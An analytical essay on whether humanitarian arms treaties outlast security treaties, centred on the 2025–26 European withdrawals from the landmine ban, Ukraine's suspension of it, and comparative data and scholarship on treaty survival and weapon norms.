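Aleksandra Zielińska of the campaign group WeMove Europe is the source for Latvia's and Lithuania's plans (Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*). *Landmine Monitor 2026*, which the campaign published on 24 November, provides the figures for Finland and Poland. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies (The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026)). Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, so its plan would roughly replace them.

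The armed forces of three of these countries had recently said they could manage without landmines. Finland's forces said in 2022 that they did not see mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, that watching over minefields would tie up many people, and that more modern weapons could work better. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could achieve its military objectives without leaving the treaty, but three months later his government joined the call to leave.

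Poland's government argued that obeying the ban while Russia ignored it created a dangerous imbalance (UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*). Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence commission, claimed that Ukraine had slowed the invasion early on with almost three million anti-personnel mines. No public evidence supports this figure, which would imply a huge treaty violation by Ukraine, a member. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International objected that nobody had presented data showing that such mines had stopped Russian troops. He said military experts attributed the delay to several belts of defences.

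Anti-personnel mines can still be useful as part of those defences, for example by making it harder for soldiers on foot to clear anti-tank mines. That is a reason to want some of them, but it doesn't explain why the governments' policies changed so much when their armies' assessments changed so little. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the landmine campaign, thinks the governments wanted to show voters that they were doing something about Russia. Her organisation has an obvious interest in that explanation, though the Latvian and Estonian assessments make it plausible.

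Until shortly before they left, the five countries condemned Russia's use of mines and voted for the UN's annual resolution supporting the ban. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries urged every state to join the treaty. The UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and at least 22 members criticised the withdrawals, but *Landmine Monitor 2025* called the public reaction from members and other key stakeholders "relatively muted". The departing countries had followed the treaty's rules, so critics could not accuse them of a breach.

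### Ukraine's suspension

Article 20 of the landmine treaty lets any member withdraw with six months' notice and a full explanation. A member at war when the six months run out remains bound until the conflict ends. This rule prevents states from dropping the ban just when they most want mines, but it also gives a country that fears invasion a reason to withdraw before a war starts.

Ukraine was already at war with Russia when it announced its withdrawal from the landmine ban on 29 June 2025 (The Nation's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge*), so the withdrawal would have had no legal effect until the war ended. On 18 July it instead notified the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty for the duration of the war.

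Because Russia isn't a party to the landmine ban, the bill in the Ukrainian parliament could not use the Vienna Convention's rules on breaches. It relied instead on the Convention's Article 62, which allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. Ukraine argued that it had joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that the invasion had destroyed that assurance.

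The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, reject this argument for several reasons. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, and the treaty allows no reservations. Ukraine may not have expected an invasion on this scale, but it knowingly joined a treaty written to apply in war. This objection is especially strong because Article 20 covers members at war, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody foresaw a war.

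The campaign also argues, less convincingly, that under Article 73 of the Vienna Convention the rule on changed circumstances doesn't apply during armed conflict. The article provides only that the convention does not "prejudge" questions about treaties that arise from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves the matter to other law and doesn't forbid a suspension. In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed that a state defending itself may suspend treaties that are incompatible with self-defence, which would seem to help Ukraine. But its commentary excluded rules designed to apply in armed conflict, and the landmine ban is such a rule.

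Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, also defended the decision in simpler terms, saying that Ukraine could not stay bound by limits its enemy didn't have. This is a strong argument about fairness, since Russia is the aggressor and has laid far more mines. It also makes Ukraine's obligations depend on Russia's, a form of reciprocity the treaty was written to exclude.

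Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting concluded that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains bound (Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*). The meeting called on Ukraine to keep working with the other members but imposed no penalty. A penalty was unlikely because many members were also helping Ukraine fight the war or clear its land of mines.

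The decision upheld the treaty's legal force but did not change Ukraine's conduct, which had broken the ban even before the suspension. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although the treaty bans acquiring them as well as using them. Ukraine is still investigating reports that its forces fired rockets carrying PFM-1 mines into the Izium area in 2022, while Russia occupied it. Any such mines probably came from the stockpile that Ukraine should have destroyed by 2010.

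*Landmine Monitor 2026* found that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, including some made on 3D printers and others dropped by drones. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how many there are, but iG describes the scale as much smaller than Russia's. Ukraine's choice fits the earlier model's prediction that a serious enough threat can outweigh stigma.

### An accusation between members

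In July 2025 three Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border set off a mine, and a soldier lost a leg in another explosion a week later. Thailand said the mines were newly laid Soviet-designed PMN-2s and blamed Cambodian troops. Four days of fighting over the disputed border followed the second explosion. Cambodia denied laying the mines and said they were left over from its past wars. A British mine expert who examined photographs of the mines judged that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months.

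If Thailand is right, one member of the ban used mines against another member's army, which is much closer to the breach the theory is about than anything in Ukraine. Thailand asked Cambodia for clarification through the UN Secretary-General on 24 July, during the fighting, sent further evidence in August and briefed 40 diplomats in Geneva. Cambodia replied in October, after the two governments had agreed in September to coordinate mine clearance along the border. Thailand didn't suspend the treaty or announce that it would lay its own mines.

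Thailand's restraint is evidence that a humanitarian treaty can survive a dangerous accusation between rivals. But Thailand may also have had tactical reasons not to lay mines, because doing so would have undermined a useful case against Cambodia, and its army was much stronger than Cambodia's. *Landmine Monitor 2026* still treats the reports of new mine use on this border as unconfirmed.

### More mines and more casualties

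Besides Ukraine, *Landmine Monitor 2026* names Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea as governments that used anti-personnel mines in the period it covers. It also lists the United States as a possible user. Researchers found visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026 (Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*). The system, called Gator, can also scatter anti-personnel mines. Rebels and other armed groups used mines in several countries, including some treaty members.

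The report lists 15 states outside the treaty that make anti-personnel mines or keep the option to do so, up from 12 a year earlier. Five of them (India, Myanmar, Russia, South Korea and now Poland) appear to be producing or developing mines.

Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and 1,955 of them died. At least 84% of the victims were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children (Boursorama). Of the 54 countries and territories with casualties, 39 belong to the treaty, often because they are still clearing mines from old wars.

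The withdrawals did not cause the rise in casualties, because the five departing countries had not laid any mines. Syria accounted for most of the worldwide increase of 650. Its total rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as people returned to mined land after the fall of the Assad government (Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)). Myanmar, where the army and the groups fighting it both use mines widely, had the most casualties, with 1,891, but this was down from 2,029. Neither country has joined the ban. If the withdrawals lead to civilian deaths, they will do so later, when some of the new mines are in the ground.

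### Three new members

The Marshall Islands ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in March 2025 and Tonga joined that June, bringing the membership to 166. Five withdrawals reduced it to 161, and Lebanon became the 162nd member on 1 May 2026. The treaty took effect there on 1 November.

The two Pacific countries gave up very little, since the Marshall Islands has no army and Tonga's is tiny. Lebanon had shown interest in the ban since the early 2000s but cited its security situation as an obstacle, and then joined during an armed conflict. Campaigners present this as a reply to the European countries that left. Human Rights Watch (2026) also notes that Lebanon has never produced or exported anti-personnel mines and has nearly 16 square kilometres of land contaminated with them. Mines and other explosive remnants killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024. Joining gives Lebanon a right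 to seek help with clearance, and its own mines would do little against air strikes, its main danger.

The net loss of four members since mid-2025 understates the damage, because Finland and Poland were among the few members for which giving up mines was a real military sacrifice. Both have large land armies and border Russia, the country most likely to attack them. No country outside their region has followed them so far, but Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt fears that others will cite the European example when they face a similar threat.

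### A ban no nuclear power has joined

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came out of the same humanitarian movement. The UN General Assembly set up the 2017 negotiations by majority vote, so no nuclear power could block them. All nine nuclear powers stayed away, as did nearly all of NATO. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 members. It forbids them to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station such weapons on their territory.

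No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the nuclear weapons ban. Almost all its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining the ban required little further military sacrifice. Its five years without a withdrawal are therefore weak evidence of durability. Supporters would answer that its purpose is to increase the stigma on nuclear weapons, including for states outside it, but there's no clear sign yet that this has changed what any nuclear power deploys.

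The text of the nuclear weapons ban mixes humanitarian and security ideas. A member may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", much as the United States could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It must give twelve months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice period ends, it stays bound until it is no longer a party to that conflict. This rule is close to the one that prevented Ukraine from leaving the landmine ban. The members scheduled their first review conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York, under a South African president. South Africa, the only member that has had its own nuclear weapons, built six and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, long before the ban existed.

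## Do humanitarian treaties last longer once the cases are counted?

Humanitarian treaties do better in a simple count. The table lists thirteen agreements from the last three sections. "Collapse" means a treaty ended or stopped binding the main rivals, and a plus sign means it hasn't collapsed yet. The scores are all judgements. Those for legal force and membership describe late 2026, while those for compliance cover a treaty's whole life.

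| Treaty | Type | Parties | Main rivals inside? | Main defection | Years to collapse | Legal force | Membership | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval | Security | 5 | Yes | Withdrawal, 1934 | 2 | Ended | None | Uneven |
| ABM | Security | 2 | Yes | Breach, 1983 | 19 | Ended | None | Uneven |
| INF | Security | 2 | Yes, but not China | Breach, 2014 | 5 | Ended | None | Uneven |
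| New START | Security | 2 | Yes, but not China | Suspension, 2023 | 3 | Ended | None | Good on limits, poor on inspections |
| CFE | Security | About 30 | Until 2023 | Suspension, 2007 | 16 | Low | Low | Uneven |
| Open Skies | Security | 32 | Until 2020–21 | Breach, 2014 | 6–7 | High | Low | Uneven |
| NPT | Security | 190 or 191 | Most | Breach, 1991; withdrawal, 2003 | 35+ | High | High | Uneven |
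| Geneva Protocol | Mixed | Over 140 | Yes | Breach, 1935 | 91+ | High | High | Uneven |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Mixed | 189 | Most | Breach, 1970s | 50+ | High | High | Poor, now unknown |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mixed | 193 | Most | Breach, 2013 | 13+ | High | High | Uneven |
| Mine Ban | Humanitarian | 162 | No | Breach, 2008; withdrawals, 2025–26 | 18+ | High | Medium | Uneven |
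| Cluster Munitions | Humanitarian | About 110 | No | Withdrawal, 2025 | 1+ | High | Medium | Good |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Humanitarian | Over 70 | No | None | n/a | High | Low | Good, barely tested |

Four of the seven security treaties have ended, and two more have lost the rivals whose forces mattered most. None of the six humanitarian or mixed treaties has ended. If four endings fell at random among the thirteen treaties, all four would be security treaties only about one time in twenty. The common explanation therefore looks right when judged only by which treaties are still in force. Compliance and membership give it less support. Compliance is uneven in every group, and the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of all three humanitarian treaties.

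### One exit ends a small treaty

Of the four treaties that ended, three had two parties and one had five. The other nine each have about thirty or more, and all nine still exist in law, although NATO's members have suspended the CFE Treaty. The number of parties therefore separates the two groups without exception, but purpose doesn't, because three of the survivors are security treaties. If four of the thirteen treaties had ended at random, the chance that they would be the four smallest is 1 in 715. That figure overstates the evidence, since it's easy to find a dividing line that works after seeing the results. But there is a simple reason to expect size to matter.

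Suppose each party has a 2% chance of leaving in any year, whatever the others do.

- A two-party treaty lasts only while both stay. Its chance of lasting 30 years is 0.98 to the power 60, or about 30%.
- For a five-party treaty that ends when any party leaves, like the Washington Naval Treaty, the chance is 0.98 to the power 150, or about 5%.
- A 160-party treaty can continue without the states that leave. Each party has about a 55% chance of staying for 30 years, so the treaty would expect to lose about 73 members and keep 87.

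Every government in this example is equally committed, but the large treaty would still count as a success in a tally of surviving treaties after losing nearly half its members.

Under the Washington treaty's rule, the NPT would have ended in 2003 and the landmine ban in 2025. One could compare treaties on that basis, by how long each was in force before any member withdrew. The first withdrawal came after about 30 years for the ABM, INF and CFE treaties, 33 for the NPT, 19 for Open Skies and 13 for the Washington treaty. For the humanitarian treaties, it came after 27 years for the landmine ban and 15 for the cluster munition ban. The humanitarian treaties have no advantage on this measure, but it is unfair to large treaties, which have more members that might leave.

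### How often do members leave?

Exits per member are a fairer measure, and by that measure the largest security treaty, the NPT, has kept its members better than the largest humanitarian one, the landmine ban. The landmine ban has lost five of roughly 165 members (3%), or about 0.1% a year. The NPT has lost one of about 191 (0.5%) in twice the time, or about 0.01% a year.

Parties withdrew from the small security treaties at more than ten times the landmine ban's rate. Counting each party's years separately, the Washington, ABM, INF and New START treaties had about 220 years of membership between them and three withdrawals, or 1.4% a year. New START expired. Small size therefore can't be the whole reason these treaties ended, and the difference in withdrawal rates is the best support in the count for the common explanation.

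But every party to those four treaties had a military rival in the same treaty, while most members of the landmine ban don't expect anyone to invade them. Seven members of the ban had a land border with Russia and no alliance with it: Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine. Five of them left, Ukraine declared a suspension, and Norway has done neither. The seven had about 140 years of membership in total, which gives an exit rate of 3% to 4% a year, higher than the rate in the four small security treaties.

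Five exits are a weak basis for estimating a rate, and because the governments acted together, one could reasonably count them as a single decision. Exits from security treaties also cluster. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the Trump administration took the United States out of both the INF and Open Skies treaties. It also describes the George W. Bush administration, which left the ABM Treaty, as usually preferring unilateral or ad hoc measures to formal agreements. These cases fit poorly with the assumptions in the 2% example that each party decides independently and that the risk never changes.

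### A baseline from other treaties

Withdrawals from treaties of every kind give a rough baseline. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) used records from the United Nations and other treaty offices to count 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals equaled 0.5% to 1.3% of all ratifications registered since 1945, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year.

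At a withdrawal rate of 0.2% per member per year, a two-party treaty would have an 89% chance of lasting 30 years, and a 160-party treaty would lose about nine members on average in that time. The 2% rate is therefore far too high for ordinary treaties, though it's close to the rate for the small pacts between military rivals. The landmine ban's losses so far are about normal for a multilateral treaty, and the NPT's are exceptionally low.

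The comparison is rough because Helfer's figures cover subjects from labour standards to shipping. Some exits are administrative, as when a state that joins a revised convention automatically leaves the old one. He excluded two-party treaties, partly because a single exit ends them, a problem that also distorts the simple count of arms treaties. His data also end two decades before the European states left the landmine ban.

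Helfer also found that states had withdrawn from only 3.5% of the multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, but from 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the war. He suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, after which states start to leave. If so, the cluster munition and nuclear weapons bans may have few or no exits simply because they are young.

A few treaties also seem to account for many of the exits. The table in this section consists mostly of treaties known for their crises, so it is not a random sample. Six of its ten multilateral treaties have lost at least one member, a far higher share than Helfer's 3.5%.

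A count limited to arms control would be a better baseline. Uppsala University has built a database for this purpose. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes it as a comprehensive overview of agreements since 1817. The database has separate datasets on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, how parties verify compliance, and how the agreements relate to one another.

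The charts in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* include a running total of treaty withdrawals and the rates at which states have joined the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction. A running total can only rise, and it tends to rise faster as states conclude and join more treaties. Showing whether treaties have become less durable would require dividing withdrawals by membership, as Helfer did. Testing the common explanation would also require separating the treaties by purpose, which the centre's charts don't do.

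### Security agreements that lasted a century

The security treaties in the table may give too bleak a picture of agreements between rivals. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, compared 22 agreements or groups of agreements from the end of the First World War onwards. He scored each on how long it lasted, whether the parties still carried it out, and whether they went to war and why. By his scores, 13 succeeded, 5 partly succeeded and 4 failed.

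Three of the successes are about a century old and still in force. They are the 1920 treaty on Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, the 1921 convention on the Åland Islands, in the Baltic, and the 1936 Montreux Convention on the Turkish Straits. Each restricts military activity in a strategic place that states didn't want their rivals to control. All three are security agreements, and they have outlasted every treaty in the table except the Geneva Protocol.

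Lippert used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome, instead of estimating the average effect of each condition. He considered four conditions:

- whether the agreement involved rival great powers;
- whether it set numerical limits on whole national forces;
- whether it demilitarised a particular area;
- whether it gave authority to an outside body.

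Agreements that set national limits between rival great powers, without an outside body or a demilitarised area, tended to fail. The London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty all fit this description. Four agreements between rival great powers succeeded without an outside body, and these demilitarised an area and set no national limits. Three are the century-old agreements, and the fourth is the 1923 agreement on the Turkish Straits, which the Montreux Convention replaced.

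Great-power rivalry by itself made less difference to an agreement's success than the kind of limit it set. In Lippert's scores, 8 of the 15 agreements involving rival great powers fully succeeded, compared with 5 of the 7 others. Only 3 of the 9 agreements with national limits fully succeeded, compared with 10 of the 13 without them. He argues that national limits adapt poorly when the balance of power or the alliances change, as they did when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. An agreement to demilitarise an island needs less revision, but it also restrains the great powers much less, which may be part of the reason such agreements last.

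In a related study of 19 agreements, Lippert found that eight of the nine involving a state outside the rivalry fully succeeded, compared with one of the other ten. Outside states may prefer to support agreements that are easy to keep, so these figures don't prove that their involvement caused the success.

The scores depend on judgement. Lippert rated the peace agreements after the Second World War a half success in the study of 19 agreements and a full success in the study of 22. The Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk agreements had the same four conditions, yet only the Minsk agreements failed. Agreements also look much less durable when measured by legal force than by his success scores. Of the 29 agreements in a longer list in Lippert's thesis, 10 are in force, 16 are no longer valid, one has been suspended, one has been replaced, and one never entered into force.

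Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), measured duration more directly. She took a list of 48 agreements made since 1945, kept the 29 that had entered into force, and called those that lasted more than 24 years "long". She counted a treaty as continuing if a later one replaced it, so a series of short treaties could count as one long one. Most of the agreements that didn't fit the pattern she found were too young to have lasted 24 years.

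Budlong reports that Andrew Reddie, whose work she builds on, found no significant difference in compliance between two-party treaties and larger ones. She didn't make this comparison herself. If he is right, a large membership may protect a treaty's legal existence without making its members more likely to comply.

None of these studies tests whether a humanitarian purpose makes an arms treaty last longer. Lippert excludes humanitarian treaties, Budlong's data don't distinguish agreements by their goals, and Helfer doesn't analyse arms treaties separately. Their results can correct the simple count but don't provide an estimate of how humanitarian framing affects a treaty's survival.

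### Treaties that are hard to sort or still running

With thirteen cases, one disputed label can change the result. Lippert, for example, doesn't count the NPT as an agreement between rivals. Without it, every security treaty here has ended or lost its main rivals, and the common explanation looks almost perfect. The three mixed treaties matter even more, because none has lost a member and adding them to the humanitarian group would make that group look far more durable. But governments negotiated all three, and for decades many states treated the Geneva Protocol as a reciprocal promise.

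Sorting treaties by effect instead of purpose would still leave some hard to classify. Lippert says the landmine and cluster munition bans aim to reduce the human cost of war, but accepts that they can affect military capabilities, especially for defence. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), a list from a Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes treaties open to all states from regional ones. This distinction is easier to apply consistently, but it sorts treaties by which states may join, so it can't separate the effect of a treaty's purpose from the effect of its size.

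Treaties still in force are also hard to count as survivors, because they may yet end. The landmine ban has been in force for 27 years. At that age the ABM and INF treaties would also have counted as survivors, but the ABM Treaty ended less than three years later and the INF Treaty about four years later. The cluster munition ban is only 16 years old and the nuclear weapons ban is not yet six, so their survival so far is weak evidence of whether they will last the next 30 years.

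No humanitarian treaty in the count has had to keep rival great powers as members, either. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the NPT, the Geneva Protocol and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but these are security or mixed treaties. The nearest tests for humanitarian treaties are smaller rivals in the landmine ban, such as Greece and Turkey or Thailand and Cambodia, and all four countries are still members.

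## Is it the humanitarian framing that makes the difference?

A humanitarian purpose could make a treaty last by making it politically damaging to have the weapon. But the humanitarian bans may also have lasted because most members had little use for the weapons, or because the governments most likely to leave never joined. The withdrawals from the landmine ban help separate these explanations, because the members that left had made the same promise as the ones that stayed.

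### How condemnation might restrain governments

Gas killed about 2% of the American soldiers it injured in the First World War, a far smaller share than bullets and shells did, yet governments came to condemn gas and not shells. Richard Price, a political scientist, argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the weapon's physical effects can't explain this. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague had renounced shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, when no army depended on them. Critics then had a rule to cite, and people came to treat each use of gas as an outrage rather than as ordinary warfare. Stigma can also make a weapon less useful over time, because armies that doubted they would get permission to use gas had less reason to train with it.

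The Pacific war supports Price's argument. Gas would have worked well against Japanese soldiers in caves and bunkers, and by 1944 Japan had little ability to retaliate with it, but the United States didn't use it. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint in Europe but little of it in the Pacific. Still, by May 1945, after heavy American losses on Iwo Jima and Okinawa, the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, was willing to consider using gas.

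Nina Tannenwald makes a similar argument in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The United States fought North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq, none of which had nuclear weapons at the time, without using its own. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed with President Eisenhower that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them. But American leaders also worried about the Soviet response, allied opinion and a lack of good targets, and it is hard to tell how much moral revulsion added to these concerns.

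Both books are mainly about using weapons, while most of the treaties compared here limit possessing them. The nuclear powers have gone eighty years without using their warheads but still keep thousands of them, so states can strongly want to own a weapon even when there is a strong stigma against using it.

Survey experiments suggest that public revulsion at nuclear weapons is weaker than the word "taboo" implies. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose how to destroy a fictional al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. When nuclear and conventional weapons had the same 90% chance of success, about one in five people preferred the nuclear strike. When the chance of success with conventional weapons fell to 45%, about half did. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a fictional war with Iran in which the United States could either lose 20,000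 more soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians. More than half preferred the bomb, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it.

These answers concern hypothetical wars and come from people who didn't have to make the decision. Hultman and Norris, in *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm?*, cite other surveys and experiments in which the public did take international norms into account. The findings are compatible if most people dislike a condemned weapon but will accept it once it offers a large enough advantage. The earlier model represents this dislike as a cost, c, that matters but has a limit.

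### Can a rule survive when states break it?

Political scientists use the word "norm" for a shared expectation about how states should behave, and they disagree about whether norms die. Panke and Petersohn (2016) argue from six cases in *Norm challenges and norm death* that some do. They say a norm dies when its challengers are stronger than its defenders, the wider environment is changing and the rule is too precise to reinterpret, while a vague rule in a stable environment survives with a narrower meaning.

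The landmine ban is precise. A government that expects an invasion can't read an exception into "never under any circumstances", so it has to comply, break the rule or leave. The five countries that left were not stronger than the roughly 160 that stayed, which may be why the ban survived their departure.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reply that norms usually change or are replaced rather than die. They re-examine alleged deaths, including those of the norms against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and conclude that norms can survive frequent violation because they belong to larger structures of rules. They may be right, but this is a low standard for survival. The submarine rules of 1930 stayed in force through a world war, but both sides ignored them, so they did not protect the crews of merchant ships. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International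 Relations* (2025) notes that scholars reach competing conclusions about how robust norms are, depending on the concepts and theories they start from.

A norm's survival may depend on what its challengers say as well as what they do. *International Norm Disputes*, a book that compares six contested norms, finds that norms tend to weaken when challengers reject their core claims but hold up when the dispute is only about how to apply them. The governments that left the landmine ban mostly avoided attacking its core claims. Finland's Foreign Ministry promised continued support for the treaty's humanitarian goals while announcing that the country was leaving to get mines back (*Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Drawing on interviews with Lithuanian policymakers, officers and security experts, Urbonaitė's *Security over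 Stigma* (2026) describes the exit as a coordinated regional response to Russia, not a rejection of humanitarian norms.

Officials have an obvious reason to describe their decision this way. But the description is also weak evidence that the stigma still exists, since a government that felt no pressure wouldn't need to reassure anyone. However, the treaty's core claim is that no circumstances justify mines, and a government that wants an exception for countries under threat is disputing that claim.

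Two other findings help explain why the landmine ban was vulnerable. Hultman and Norris cite research suggesting that norms decay when violations go unpunished. The Stimson Center reports widespread criticism and outrage at the plan by Poland and the Baltic states to leave the ban, but withdrawing was lawful and brought no sanctions. A state that left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to build a bomb could expect sanctions or worse. *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (2018) argues that related norms can protect one another when they are consistent and have strong institutions and legal backing. The ban on chemical weapons is supported by an old prohibition on poison, the Geneva Protocol and an inspectorate.

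The landmine ban is also one of several related agreements, including the cluster munition ban and the older laws of war, but these didn't protect it. Lithuania left the cluster munition ban in the same month it joined the call to leave the landmine ban. Related treaties may therefore share a weakness if they all depend on the belief that a major war is unlikely.

### What a weapon is worth

The case for military value draws on a much longer record. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, reviews attempts to control weapons from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. It builds on lists of factors by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both rank a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

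Scharre and Lamberth divide the factors into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and the danger of upsetting a military balance or the social order. A state weighs how much it wants the weapon against how much it wants to keep it from its enemies. Feasibility depends on whether the rule draws a clear line, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can check on one another, and how many states must take part.

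The table applies these factors to two weapons. Some of the entries are judgements that go beyond the review.

| Factor | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Moderate, since gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, but the enemy may reply in kind | Low for most states, higher for those defending a long land border |
| Horror | Very high | High, mainly because mines kill civilians long after a war |
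| Clear line | Yes: no gas | Yes, though the definition leaves out anti-vehicle mines |
| Ability to comply | Good, since commanders control the stocks | Good in peacetime, but mines are cheap and easy to make again |
| Checking | International inspectors | National reports and campaigners' research |
| States needed | Many, and nearly all have joined | Many, and Russia, China and the United States are outside |

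Neither horror nor usefulness alone explains which weapons states give up. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but their unique military value has prevented disarmament. If only usefulness mattered, far more armies would use gas, because it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks that restrict their view, breathing and aim. The CNAS review also cites the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. Many armed forces could build such lasers, which would have some military value, but none has fielded them. However, the ban still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so armies gave up little.

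Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of reprisal, not international condemnation, restrains armies in the heat of war, though the Pacific war is a partial exception. They count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states do, whatever its legal status, so their evidence is more about compliance than about whether states stay in treaties.

For landmines, they suggest that many governments joined after the Cold War feeling that they were giving up weapons they "weren't using anyway". This explains why joining was easy, and why some members wanted the weapon back once Russia looked dangerous. But military value is hard to measure separately from what governments want. Military leaders in three of the five departing countries had said they could manage without mines, so predictions of who would leave based on those assessments would have been wrong. Wareham and Lodenius (2025),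 in *leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk*, argue that withdrawal makes harm to civilians more likely without improving a country's protection. If they are right, the governments responded to how useful mines seemed in a frightening period, not necessarily to how useful mines were.

### Senators and treaties

Domestic politics can also change a government's decision while the weapon and the threat stay much the same. A comparison of 24 American treaty decisions between 1963 and 2021 tests this by coding each decision yes or no on four conditions: a Republican president, a strong conservative group among Republican senators, a treaty that lacks reciprocity, and a date after the Cold War. It then looks for the combinations that go with obstruction, meaning a withdrawal, a refusal to sign or a failure to ratify. The Senate matters because ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds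 of its votes.

The United States obstructed a treaty in nine of the 24 cases. In five, it had a Republican president and a strong conservative group in the Senate. These were the withdrawals from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) and Open Skies treaties, the refusals to join the cluster munition and nuclear weapons bans, and the withdrawal of the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty. In three others, a Democratic president faced a treaty that seemed one-sided. These were the landmine ban, a nuclear test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999, and SALT II, a Soviet-American treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that President Carter shelved after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

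The first combination covers both security and humanitarian treaties, so a treaty's purpose doesn't seem to have protected it from hostile senators and presidents. The second suggests that a humanitarian treaty can be at a disadvantage in Washington, where the landmine ban looked unfair because it would bind the United States while Russia and China stayed out. According to the humanitarian theory, this kind of duty, which holds whatever rivals do, makes treaties durable. In the case of the landmine ban, it also helped keep out the United States, which might later have left.

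The comparison only partly explains why treaties last. It covers decisions to enter or leave treaties but not decisions to stay, so it can't explain why Reagan kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty after the Krasnoyarsk radar, or why Obama kept the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it. The ninth case, George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, fits neither combination. Five months later, under the same conditions, he signed a new treaty with Russia on nuclear warheads.

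The American pattern doesn't easily apply to Europe either. All five parliaments approved leaving the landmine ban by large majorities, so the strength of one party or faction can't have been decisive. Fear of Russia may have been so common that no party wanted to defend the treaty.

### One treaty, different neighbours

Every member of the landmine ban accepted the same text and the same humanitarian argument, so the framing can't explain why some left and others stayed. Location explains most of the difference. All five members that left border Russia or its ally Belarus, and no member elsewhere has left. Ukraine, the only remaining member to declare the ban inoperative, was fighting Russia when it did so.

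Location explains only part of the pattern, however. Norway also borders Russia and is still a member. The treaty's final negotiations took place in Oslo, so leaving would embarrass the Norwegian government more than most. But Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, in the far north, whereas Finland's is more than 1,300. Norway may therefore have stayed because of stigma or because it has less use for mines. Moldova, which has Russian troops in a breakaway region, and Japan, which faces several nuclear-armed rivals across the sea, have also stayed.

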